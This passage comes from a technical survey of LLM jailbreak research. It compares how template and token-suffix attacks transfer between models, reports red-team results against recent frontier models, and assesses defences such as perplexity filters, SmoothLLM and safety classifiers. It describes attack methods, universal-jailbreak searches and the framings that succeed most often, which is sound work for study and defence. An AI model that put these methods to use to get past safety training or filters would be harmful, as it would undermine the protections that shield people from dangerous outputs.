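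$$\eta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of prompts and *α* is the attack's success rate on the source model. Unlike the PAIR comparison, the transfer rate includes prompts that failed on the source.

The ratio is meant to show how much of an attack's strength carries over to another model, but it is unstable when *α* is small. PAIR succeeded on only 14% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If 28% of the prompts it made there worked on a weaker model, the ratio would be 2, even though nearly three-quarters of the prompts failed. Averaging such ratios gives a strict source model a large influence, so the last column of the table divides the average transfer rate by the average success rate on the four source models. Xu and colleagues report those success rates elsewhere in the benchmark.

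| Attack | Transfer rate | Average of reported ratios | Success on the four sources | Transfer rate divided by source success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4% | 0.46 | 74.3% | 0.58 |
| PAP | 35.8% | 0.90 | 48.1% | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 32.3% | 0.43 | 78.5% | 0.41 |
| ActorBreaker | 30.6% | 0.62 | 63.1% | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.0% | 0.65 | 41.4% | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 | 39.0% | 0.73 |
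| DrAttack | 11.4% | 2.62 | 26.1% | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8% | 0.31 | 50.0% | 0.16 |

LLM-Adaptive, which combines a template with a token suffix, has the highest transfer rate. PAP, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo kept a larger share of their success when moved to another model, but their success rates were lower to begin with. DrAttack, which breaks a request into parts, kept the largest reported share but has one of the lowest transfer rates, so this share alone is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

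GPTFuzzer's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that readable text transfers well. Its open-slot templates are by design the most universal in the group, but they transferred worst of the template methods. One possible reason is that its search keeps whatever works on one target. Another is that developers may already have trained against the published jailbreaks it starts from.

Xu and colleagues also calculate a concentration index, which measures how evenly an attack's success is spread across *N* models:

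$$\text{CIPA}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack does equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, the same as an attack that works equally well on about six models and never on the others. ActorBreaker scores 0.11. The index measures how widely a method works when it can run a new search on each model, so a low value doesn't mean that any single prompt transfers.

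The benchmark shows that template methods differ greatly in how well they transfer. It doesn't include an attack that uses only a token suffix, so it can't show whether templates in general transfer better than suffixes.

### Do models share the habits that templates exploit?

The usual explanation for why templates transfer is that models learn from similar text and examples of helpful behaviour, so they respond similarly to a role, a story or a claim of authority. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that PAP and ReNeLLM, which present the request as part of an apparently harmless task, transfer because safety training leaves the same kinds of task uncovered in many models. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakened the same internal signal in four different models, which fits this account.

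*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) tests this more directly. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to develop persona descriptions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, then used them unchanged on Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3. Refusals fell on all three. The persona developed on GPT-4o mini also reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and 50% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the same attacks without it. These figures mostly measure refusals, not the quality of the answers.

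Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because it should also help GPTFuzzer's templates transfer, and it applies to token suffixes to some extent. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the important distinction is between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal representations.

Their argument starts with two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first turns an input *x* into an internal representation *φ*(*x*) and multiplies it by weights *w*. The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts its weights to compensate:

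$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=f(x)$$

Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, since they give the same output for every input. But if an attacker adds a vector *δ* to the representation, the first network's output changes by *w*·*δ* and the second's by *w*·*Qδ*. These are equal only if the two representations happen to be aligned. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions and *δ* is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second averages zero and is typically about 1/√*H* the size of the effect on the first, which is under 2% with 4,096 dimensions.

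Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on language models by optimising soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. These jailbroke the source model but almost never worked on others. GCG suffixes did transfer between vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The researchers optimised each suffix on two of these models and tried it on 14 others without showing them images. Success ranged from 0% to 100% for a single suffix and tended to be higher on targets built on the same language model as the sources.

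Templates and token suffixes are both text, so this distinction explains why either can transfer, but not why one would transfer better. Any advantage for templates has to come from differences in the functions that real models compute. Models may respond more similarly to ordinary prose, which all of them were trained on, than to a string of fragments that appeared in none of their training data.

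### Do token suffixes overfit?

Yang and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on what the search optimises for. If *F*<sub>A</sub> is the set of inputs that jailbreak model A and *F*<sub>B</sub> the set for model B, a transferable input lies in both. A search on model A explores only part of *F*<sub>A</sub>, and its results transfer when most of that part also lies in *F*<sub>B</sub>. GCG accepts only inputs that make the model begin with an exact phrase, which narrows the search to a region that may be specific to the source model.

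They identify two unnecessary demands in GCG's objective:

- The target phrase may not be how the model would naturally begin. After GCG had succeeded on Llama-3-8B, its loss was still well above the range for the model's ordinary responses, so the search was still pushing towards an unnatural opening.
- The objective penalises every token that differs from the target, including differences in formatting. Llama 3 and Gemma, for example, prefer bold headings where Llama 2 uses plain ones, so a target with fixed formatting fits some models better than others.

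To remove the demands, Yang and colleagues stated the wanted opening in plain words in the input and scored only the first two tokens of the response. With Llama-3-8B as the source, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Most of the gain came from stating the opening, which by itself raised the average to 44.8%. Scoring fewer tokens without stating the opening lowered the average to 14.1%.

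The change that helped suffix transfer most was therefore readable text, and the improved attack is a hybrid, like LLM-Adaptive. The main comparison doesn't include the readable instruction without an optimised string, so it is unclear how much the string contributed on the weaker targets.

The experiment also shows a drawback of unreadable text. The original GCG strings succeeded on 17.8% of requests to Vicuna-7B. HarmBench, using the same requests and classifier, found that the model answered 21.5% with nothing added. In examples from Yang and colleagues, Vicuna replied that the text was difficult to understand, and GPT-4 Turbo called it jumbled. A string that fails to transfer can make the request hard for the target model to interpret, whereas a failed template usually leaves it readable.

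Other evidence suggests that suffixes can exploit weaknesses that models share. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) tested which features of a suffix predict transfer, and the strongest predictor across models was how far the suffix moved the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusal. *SALSA* (2026) learns a distribution of suffixes and samples from it independently of the request, and the samples work on a wide range of requests and models. A suffix can evidently overfit the model it was optimised on, but how much it does depends partly on the method used to find it.

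### How similar the models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied the models instead of the text. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 inputs from each of 20 open models. A judge scored how harmful and useful each response was. An input's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores, and its success was the highest.

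To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose hidden states were closest. If *G* and *G′* are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the models agree completely about which prompts are alike. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change the score, so two networks that differ only by a rotation, as in the argument by Gupta and colleagues, would score 1. The two studies are compatible because models can share the relationships between inputs even when an attack on one model's internal representations doesn't transfer to the other.

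Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because they pooled all the jailbreak strategies, their results don't show whether readable inputs transfer better than unreadable ones.

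They then tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated, and so did GCG suffixes optimised on the imitator. The imitator was not trained on any of the other model's responses to harmful requests.

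This may also explain why GPT-3.5 was the exception in the PAIR comparison. Vicuna's developers trained the original version on conversations with OpenAI's models, so a suffix made on Vicuna was in effect made on an imitation of GPT-3.5.

### Transfer to stricter models

Transfer falls sharply when the target model's safety training is stricter than the source model's, or of a different kind. The table shows the strings that Yang and colleagues made on Llama-3-8B, where the improved version succeeded on 85.2% of requests.

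| Target model | Original GCG objective | Improved objective |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |

Strings made on Llama-2-7B did even worse on Llama-3-8B, with a success rate of 5.2%. On Qwen2-7B, success stayed near 87% however many tokens the search scored. On Llama-2-7B, success fell from 21% to 2.5% when the search scored the whole target phrase, so an overly specific objective lowers success most on strict target models.

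Templates lose strength in the same way. HarmBench's transfer versions allow a comparison on models that neither attack used as a source.

| Target model | Unmodified requests | GCG, transferred | TAP, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 45.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0% | 55.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.0% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
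| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| R2D2 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% |

TAP's prompts did better on the OpenAI models, and GCG's suffix did better on Llama-2-70B. In both cases the attack was made on a closely related model, which explains the advantage. This reason doesn't apply to Claude 1, where GCG's suffix also did better. The Claude and Gemini results also include the effect of their providers' filters.

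Xu and colleagues point out that prompts made against a strict model can fail there and still work on a weaker one, which is why PAIR's ratio exceeded 1. Developers whose models have weaker safety training are therefore exposed to prompts that failed on other companies' models as well as those that succeeded.

Related models can also differ more than their architecture suggests. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer of suffixes in either direction between a model and a copy adapted with a small set of extra trained weights. That adaptation was meant to disrupt suffix searches, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary updates. R2D2's training was similarly specific, stopping the transferred GCG suffixes but only a third of TAP's transferred prompts.

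## Do template attacks still work on the strongest models of 2026?

Template attacks still work on the strongest models, but much less often than on the models in older comparisons, and their success varies widely by developer. On Anthropic's models, published templates used unchanged almost never succeed, while attacks that rewrite each request succeed on up to about 9% of requests. On some other developers' models, a fixed combination of known techniques can still get answers to most requests in a dangerous field.

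### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to cybersecurity. The attacker had access only to the text of the replies. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attack prompts, which avoided the problem of attacker models refusing to write them, as sometimes happened in earlier studies.

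The simplest attacks were six fixed transformations of each request, including encodings, a role-play modelled on DAN and the format of an encyclopaedia article. The others were persuasion with PAP and searches with PAIR and TAP. Franco ran a small version of TAP that had three rounds and kept four prompts per round, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues kept ten.

| Attack | Feedback from the target model | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
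|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed transformations | None | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| PAP | None | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | Each reply | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| TAP | Each reply and its score | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row pools readable templates with encodings, so it doesn't give a separate rate for role-play. But only 80 of the 46,956 fixed attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Even if one transformation had produced all 80, it would have worked on 1% of the requests. Hand-written templates had an average success rate of 38.9% on the older open models in HarmBench.

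The PAIR row is the least reliable. A software fault stopped the Fable 5 run after 27 of the 55 request subcategories, and the Opus 4.8 run covered 38. Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The 4.70% rate could have risen or fallen if the run had reached the remaining subcategories, so Franco is right to call the result a lower bound only for the number of successes.

About half of TAP's successes on the two Fable models came from the several prompts it drafted in its first round, before any revision. Chao and colleagues found much the same with PAIR.

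### Resistance to framing and resistance to search

Persuasion, which rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive, succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. TAP, a search that learns from each reply, succeeded only 1.7 times as often. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to framing and much less in their resistance to search.

Fable 5 returned an empty response to nearly half of the TAP and PAP attempts. Because an empty response can't count as a success, the table also gives success rates among the attempts that got a reply.

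| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, successes among replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, successes among replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Counting only replies, TAP worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and slightly better on Fable 5.1. PAP's success rate still differed by more than a factor of ten between models.

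Like other conditional success rates, the TAP figures are hard to compare because each model replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 left the most openly harmful prompts unanswered, its 9.74% comes from milder prompts than the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. An empty response could also come from a filter outside the model, and it protects people as well as a refusal does. The first table is the better guide for someone choosing a model, and it shows that Fable 5 resisted TAP best.

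A change of attacker model also affects the comparison. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B, then attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Franco argues that a stronger attacker model should help every attack about equally, and could not explain why Fable 5.1 resisted TAP better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests. But better writing would probably help PAP more, because PAP depends on a single draft while TAP can recover from a poor one. Franco also says the gap between the two Fable models under TAP disappears when only replies are counted, although the study reports 12.07% and 9.74%. Running the newer attacker model against Fable 5 would show how much of the 18-fold difference comes from the target model.

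The best evidence for Franco's conclusion is the comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, because the same attacker model wrote the prompts for both. Persuasion succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Counting only the prompts that got a reply, it succeeded more than four times as often, while TAP's success rates on the two models were nearly equal.

Success rates also vary widely by subject. With TAP and PAP combined, 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with about 1% or less against the Fable models. Against Fable 5.1, 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation succeeded. Fable 5, the most resistant model overall, was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Franco notes that Fable 5.1 tends to fail where a request could plausibly come from a researcher, a compliance team or a novelist. The model may not recognise the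 harm there, as Zhao and colleagues found with many persuasion prompts on older models, but Franco did not look inside the models to check.

### Five judges instead of one

During each attack, one language model scored the replies and flagged apparent successes. Franco then gave every flagged reply to five other models from five companies, and counted it as a success only if at least four judged it harmful. The share of flagged replies confirmed this way ranged from 15.5% for PAIR on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for TAP on Fable 5.1.

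Dividing each confirmed rate by the share the panel upheld gives the rate a study with only the first judge would have reported.

| Campaign | First judge alone | Share upheld | After the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Opus 4.8 | 49% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| TAP on Opus 4.8 | 16% | 54.4% | 8.5% |
| PAP on Opus 4.8 | 5% | 55.2% | 3.0% |
| PAIR on Fable 5 | 16% | 29.6% | 4.7% |
| TAP on Fable 5 | 8% | 59.9% | 5.0% |
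| PAP on Fable 5 | 0.8% | 54.1% | 0.4% |
| TAP on Fable 5.1 | 9% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| PAP on Fable 5.1 | 11% | 71.8% | 7.6% |

With one judge, PAIR would have seemed three times as effective as TAP on Opus 4.8, but with the panel it was slightly less effective. The order of PAP and TAP on Fable 5.1 also reversed. Readers therefore can't correct a single-judge paper's results by lowering every figure by the same proportion, because the judge's errors may favour one attack over another.

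PAIR probably lost the most because it gave the first judge so many chances to make a mistake. It made up to 96 attempts at each request and stopped as soon as the judge reported a success. If a judge wrongly flags one failure in 200 as a success, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 96 failures about 38% of the time. PAIR would then report a success on a request that the model never answered. Using a separate judge for the final count, as HarmBench does, removes much of this error.

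The five judges also disagreed. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. The number of votes required can change which model looks weakest. When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. When four votes were required, Fable 5.1 had the highest, 8.19% against 5.76% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

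The panel can remove false successes but can't find missed ones, because it reviews only the responses the first judge flagged. This matters most for TAP on Fable 5.1, where the attacker model also served as the first judge. The panel upheld nearly everything that model flagged, so the model may have flagged only the clearest cases and missed others.

Franco has not had people check the verdicts at scale, but read a random sample of the PAP successes on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had accepted. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the request asked for. A judge that reads only the start of a response would get these wrong. Wang and colleagues assume that responses that open with a refusal contribute almost nothing to the success rate, so their assumption may no longer hold for persuasion on this model.

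### One jailbreak for a whole field

Universal jailbreaks matter most to someone planning serious harm because they can support a process that needs many interactions with the model, as Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks*. TAP and PAP generate a new prompt for each request, so Franco's success rates do not show whether any single prompt could work across many requests.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI security research nonprofit FAR.AI, searched for universal jailbreaks in four companies' models. They collected 67 known techniques, including role-play, document formats, false authority and encodings, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and cyberattacks.

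To save money, they tested each combination in stages and dropped the weak ones early. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field.

| Target model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
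| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The last two costs come from the nonprofit's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They are statistical lower bounds, since the search found nothing. The costs also assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a particular attacker would spend.

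On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one field. Static templates therefore still work very well on some leading models, at least when they are newly assembled. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts. This may explain part of the contrast with Franco's fixed transformations, though the main reason is probably that the target models differ.

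The zeros provide no evidence about TAP or PAIR, because the search excluded every method that adapts to the target's replies. They also provide little evidence about jailbreaks that work on only some requests. Franco found many of those on Opus 4.8, where TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model either.

The leaderboard's automatic judges also made the 75% threshold harder to reach. On 600 responses that people had labelled, the judges missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates held throughout, a jailbreak would need to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The miss rate may be lower for strong jailbreaks that draw detailed answers, but some combinations that truly passed 75% probably scored below it.

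Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. The result doesn't rule them out, but it shows that an attacker would rarely find one by chance, which is a meaningful obstacle.

Newer versions resisted attacks better in some areas but not in others. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biological jailbreaks that expert choices had found on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other field. Fable 5.1 improved on child safety but got worse at resisting persuasion. Results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, and none of the studies described here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

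### Why government testers broke a model that passed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. This is according to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's testing. Some of the jailbreaks worked across long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

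The leaderboard and AISI gave the same model very different tests.

| | Leaderboard | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers could see | Replies from the public service | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier verdicts |
| How they searched | 1,500 fixed combinations | Repeated rounds, with OpenAI repairing the system after each |
| What they asked for | Written answers in five fields | Cyber assistance, including long agentic tasks |
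| When they tested | The week of 13 July 2026 | Before launch |

AISI's access probably made the largest difference. A tester who sees each classifier's verdict can tell which safeguard blocked a prompt. Ordinary attackers don't get this information, so they would need longer than the few hours AISI took. But AISI did find jailbreaks, which the leaderboard's method could easily have missed.

OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, so the leaderboard may have tested a stronger system than the one AISI first attacked. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. This account comes from OpenAI, and AISI's blog listed no post about the tests by 26 October 2026.

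The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak for it in about six hours, according to The Decoder, while no jailbreak appeared on the leaderboard. In both cases, skilled people who adapted their attacks succeeded where the fixed search failed.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI added protections, the figure was zero. This is evidence that OpenAI can fix one jailbreak it already knows about, but weak evidence about unknown ones.

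### Templates on open-weight models

People can run open-weight models without outside filters. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside 11 kinds of jailbreak. The attacks came from published work, and none adapted to a model's replies during the test.

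Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65%. Role-play and other templates were the most effective, at 35.7%, followed by jailbreaks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text reached 12.0% to 14.9%, slightly above the rate for plain requests.

The average combines very different results. The rate of unsafe responses from the three smaller models rose by about 21 percentage points under attack. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These three may have learned to refuse anything they recognise as a jailbreak, they may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their responses. Maple and colleagues could not tell which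 explanation was right, and eight models are too few to show that size made the difference.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it did the same across the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, about twice the measured average under attack. The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, and we can't reliably use them to correct its results.

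The gap between role-play and encodings is more than 20 points, so judge errors are unlikely to explain all of it. They may explain some of it, because Maple and colleagues found fictional and other unusual responses harder to assess. The benchmark also counts a response as unsafe if it treats a harmful act as acceptable, even when it gives no practical help, so its 35.7% includes some responses that Franco's panel might have rejected.

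### How good are the answers?

The judges in these studies assessed whether a response was harmful, but not whether its content was correct. The biology tests by Zhu, Wang and colleagues show how much accuracy weaker and stronger Claude models lose when jailbroken.

Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. If both models normally got 80 of 100 questions right, Haiku would get about 54 right when jailbroken and Opus about 74. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, to imitate an attacker who refines the question.

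The loss was greater when a task needed more reasoning. Across the models, it averaged 21.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall. There were only five sets of questions, so the pattern could have another cause, such as question length. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on an agentic task, where an early mistake can spoil later steps.

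OpenAI, by contrast, found almost no loss of capability. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the company's best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. AISI's jailbreaks also seemed to preserve the model's performance on public cybersecurity benchmarks. The size of the loss evidently depends on the jailbreak as well as the task, and attackers can choose jailbreaks that reduce performance only slightly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on the loss when arguing that a model is safe.

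Their findings may not apply to the attacks that worked best on the newest Claude models. None of the 28 jailbreaks used a language model to rewrite the request, as PAP, PAIR and TAP do, and rewriting caused some of the largest losses in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues. A stronger model can decode a cipher but can't recover a number that the attacker model left out. Measuring the accuracy of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasive rewrites would show whether its 7.63% represents useful help.

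### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The Frontier Model Forum's severity framework rates jailbreaks by capability, breadth, and ease of discovery and use, so it can distinguish between jailbreaks with the same success rate.

By those criteria, a persuasive rewrite that gets one answer from Opus 4.8 is easy to produce but narrow, because the next request needs another prompt. The universal cyber jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are broad and easy to find. AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol unlocked the most capability, since they supported long tasks on a stronger model, but they would be much harder to discover without AISI's access.

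A universal template may take experts with special access hours to find, but anyone who obtains the text can paste it into a chat window until the developer blocks it. The framework covers only cybersecurity, so it would not apply to the failures on psychological manipulation and misinformation that Franco found in the Fable models.

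## Which defences stop templates?

No published defence stops every template. The most effective ones check what a prompt asks for or what an answer contains, because a fluent template has none of the surface features that early defences use to detect token suffixes.

### What the early defences look for

In 2023, when GCG was the best-known automated attack, researchers proposed several defences that rely on properties of its suffixes.

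A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. This works against GCG's unreadable suffixes, but the filter can't detect a scene in which a reading group discusses a novel, because the scene has the perplexity of ordinary prose. The filter's developers acknowledged that it misses manually written jailbreaks.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model on every copy. A classifier marks each response as jailbroken or not, and the majority decides the outcome. GCG tunes its suffix token by token, so a few changed characters often break it. With some kinds of edit, changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. If the edits break the attack in any one copy with probability *a*, a vote over *N* copies stops it with probability

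$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^{t}(1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the vote stops the attack more than 99% of the time if *a* is 0.8, but only 0.2% of the time if *a* is 0.1. Voting therefore helps only if the edits usually work. A model can still follow the reading-group scene when some of its words are misspelt, so *a* is close to zero for a template.

Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added a suffix shorter than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the plain request. A template usually has text on both sides of the request. Deleting from the end can't remove the text before the request, so no version contains the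 request by itself. The filter may still flag the role-play scene, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### An audit with public templates

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these three defences and three others on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios. Llama Guard 3 classified the responses, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

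Two of the added defences also vote over altered copies of the prompt. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, while semantic smoothing paraphrases or summarises the prompt. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
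| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

Four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence could not improve their results. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe, citing a 14-point increase in attack success on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM. The evidence for this is weak. A filter can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Yet the success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Variation between runs, or some other difference in procedure, probably caused these increases and could also account for much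 of the one on Phi-4. That increase has a *p*-value of about 0.03, and among 30 comparisons one or two would reach this level by chance.

The evidence that the early defences miss templates is stronger. The perplexity measure flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. Erase-and-check classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way, even after deleting half of the text, so the attack did not depend on any removable part of the template.

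Self-denoised smoothing had the clearest benefit. It halved the attack success rate on Granite 4.1, but the rate on Phi-4 rose by 12 points, which could be chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the 70% of a role-play prompt left visible largely determines the rest, so a model that fills the gaps tends to rebuild the template.

The sixth defence monitors a conversation after each turn. In a test on requests split over four turns, 42.1% of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12% of these and 15% of the rest, so its alarms barely distinguished the two groups. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations.

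The 100 prompts were static templates that nobody had optimised against these models. Developers may have trained their models to refuse such widely shared prompts, so a score of 0% is weak evidence of resistance to a search like PAIR or TAP.

### Judging the prompt by its meaning

Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard learn from labelled examples to recognise harmful requests, so they don't depend on odd text. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard and four other defences on two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured the share of an attack's successes that each defence removed:

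$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the attack success rate without the defence and *α_d* the rate with it. The table gives *ν* for Mistral and then for Llama. The safety reminder is a short instruction in the system prompt. Hidden State Guard applies a classifier to the target model's internal state before the model answers. CircuitBreaker uses extra training to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers.

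| Attack | Llama Guard | Safety reminder | Hidden State Guard | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 98%, 96% | 70%, 93% | 99%, 100% | 97%, 87% |
| PAIR | 25%, 0% | 15%, 78% | 96%, 97% | 47%, 76% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 31%, 0% | 53%, 99% | 99%, 100% | 83%, 90% |
| PAP | 33%, 36% | 1%, 94% | 100%, 100% | 68%, 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 59%, 27% | 37%, 79% | 99%, 100% | 69%, 61% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly all of GPTFuzzer's templates, probably because they resemble the published jailbreaks they descend from. It did much worse against attacks that write a new prompt for each request. For example, PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Mistral without a defence and on about 60% with Llama Guard. The safety reminder worked far better on Llama than on Mistral, so its effect depends on the model's training.

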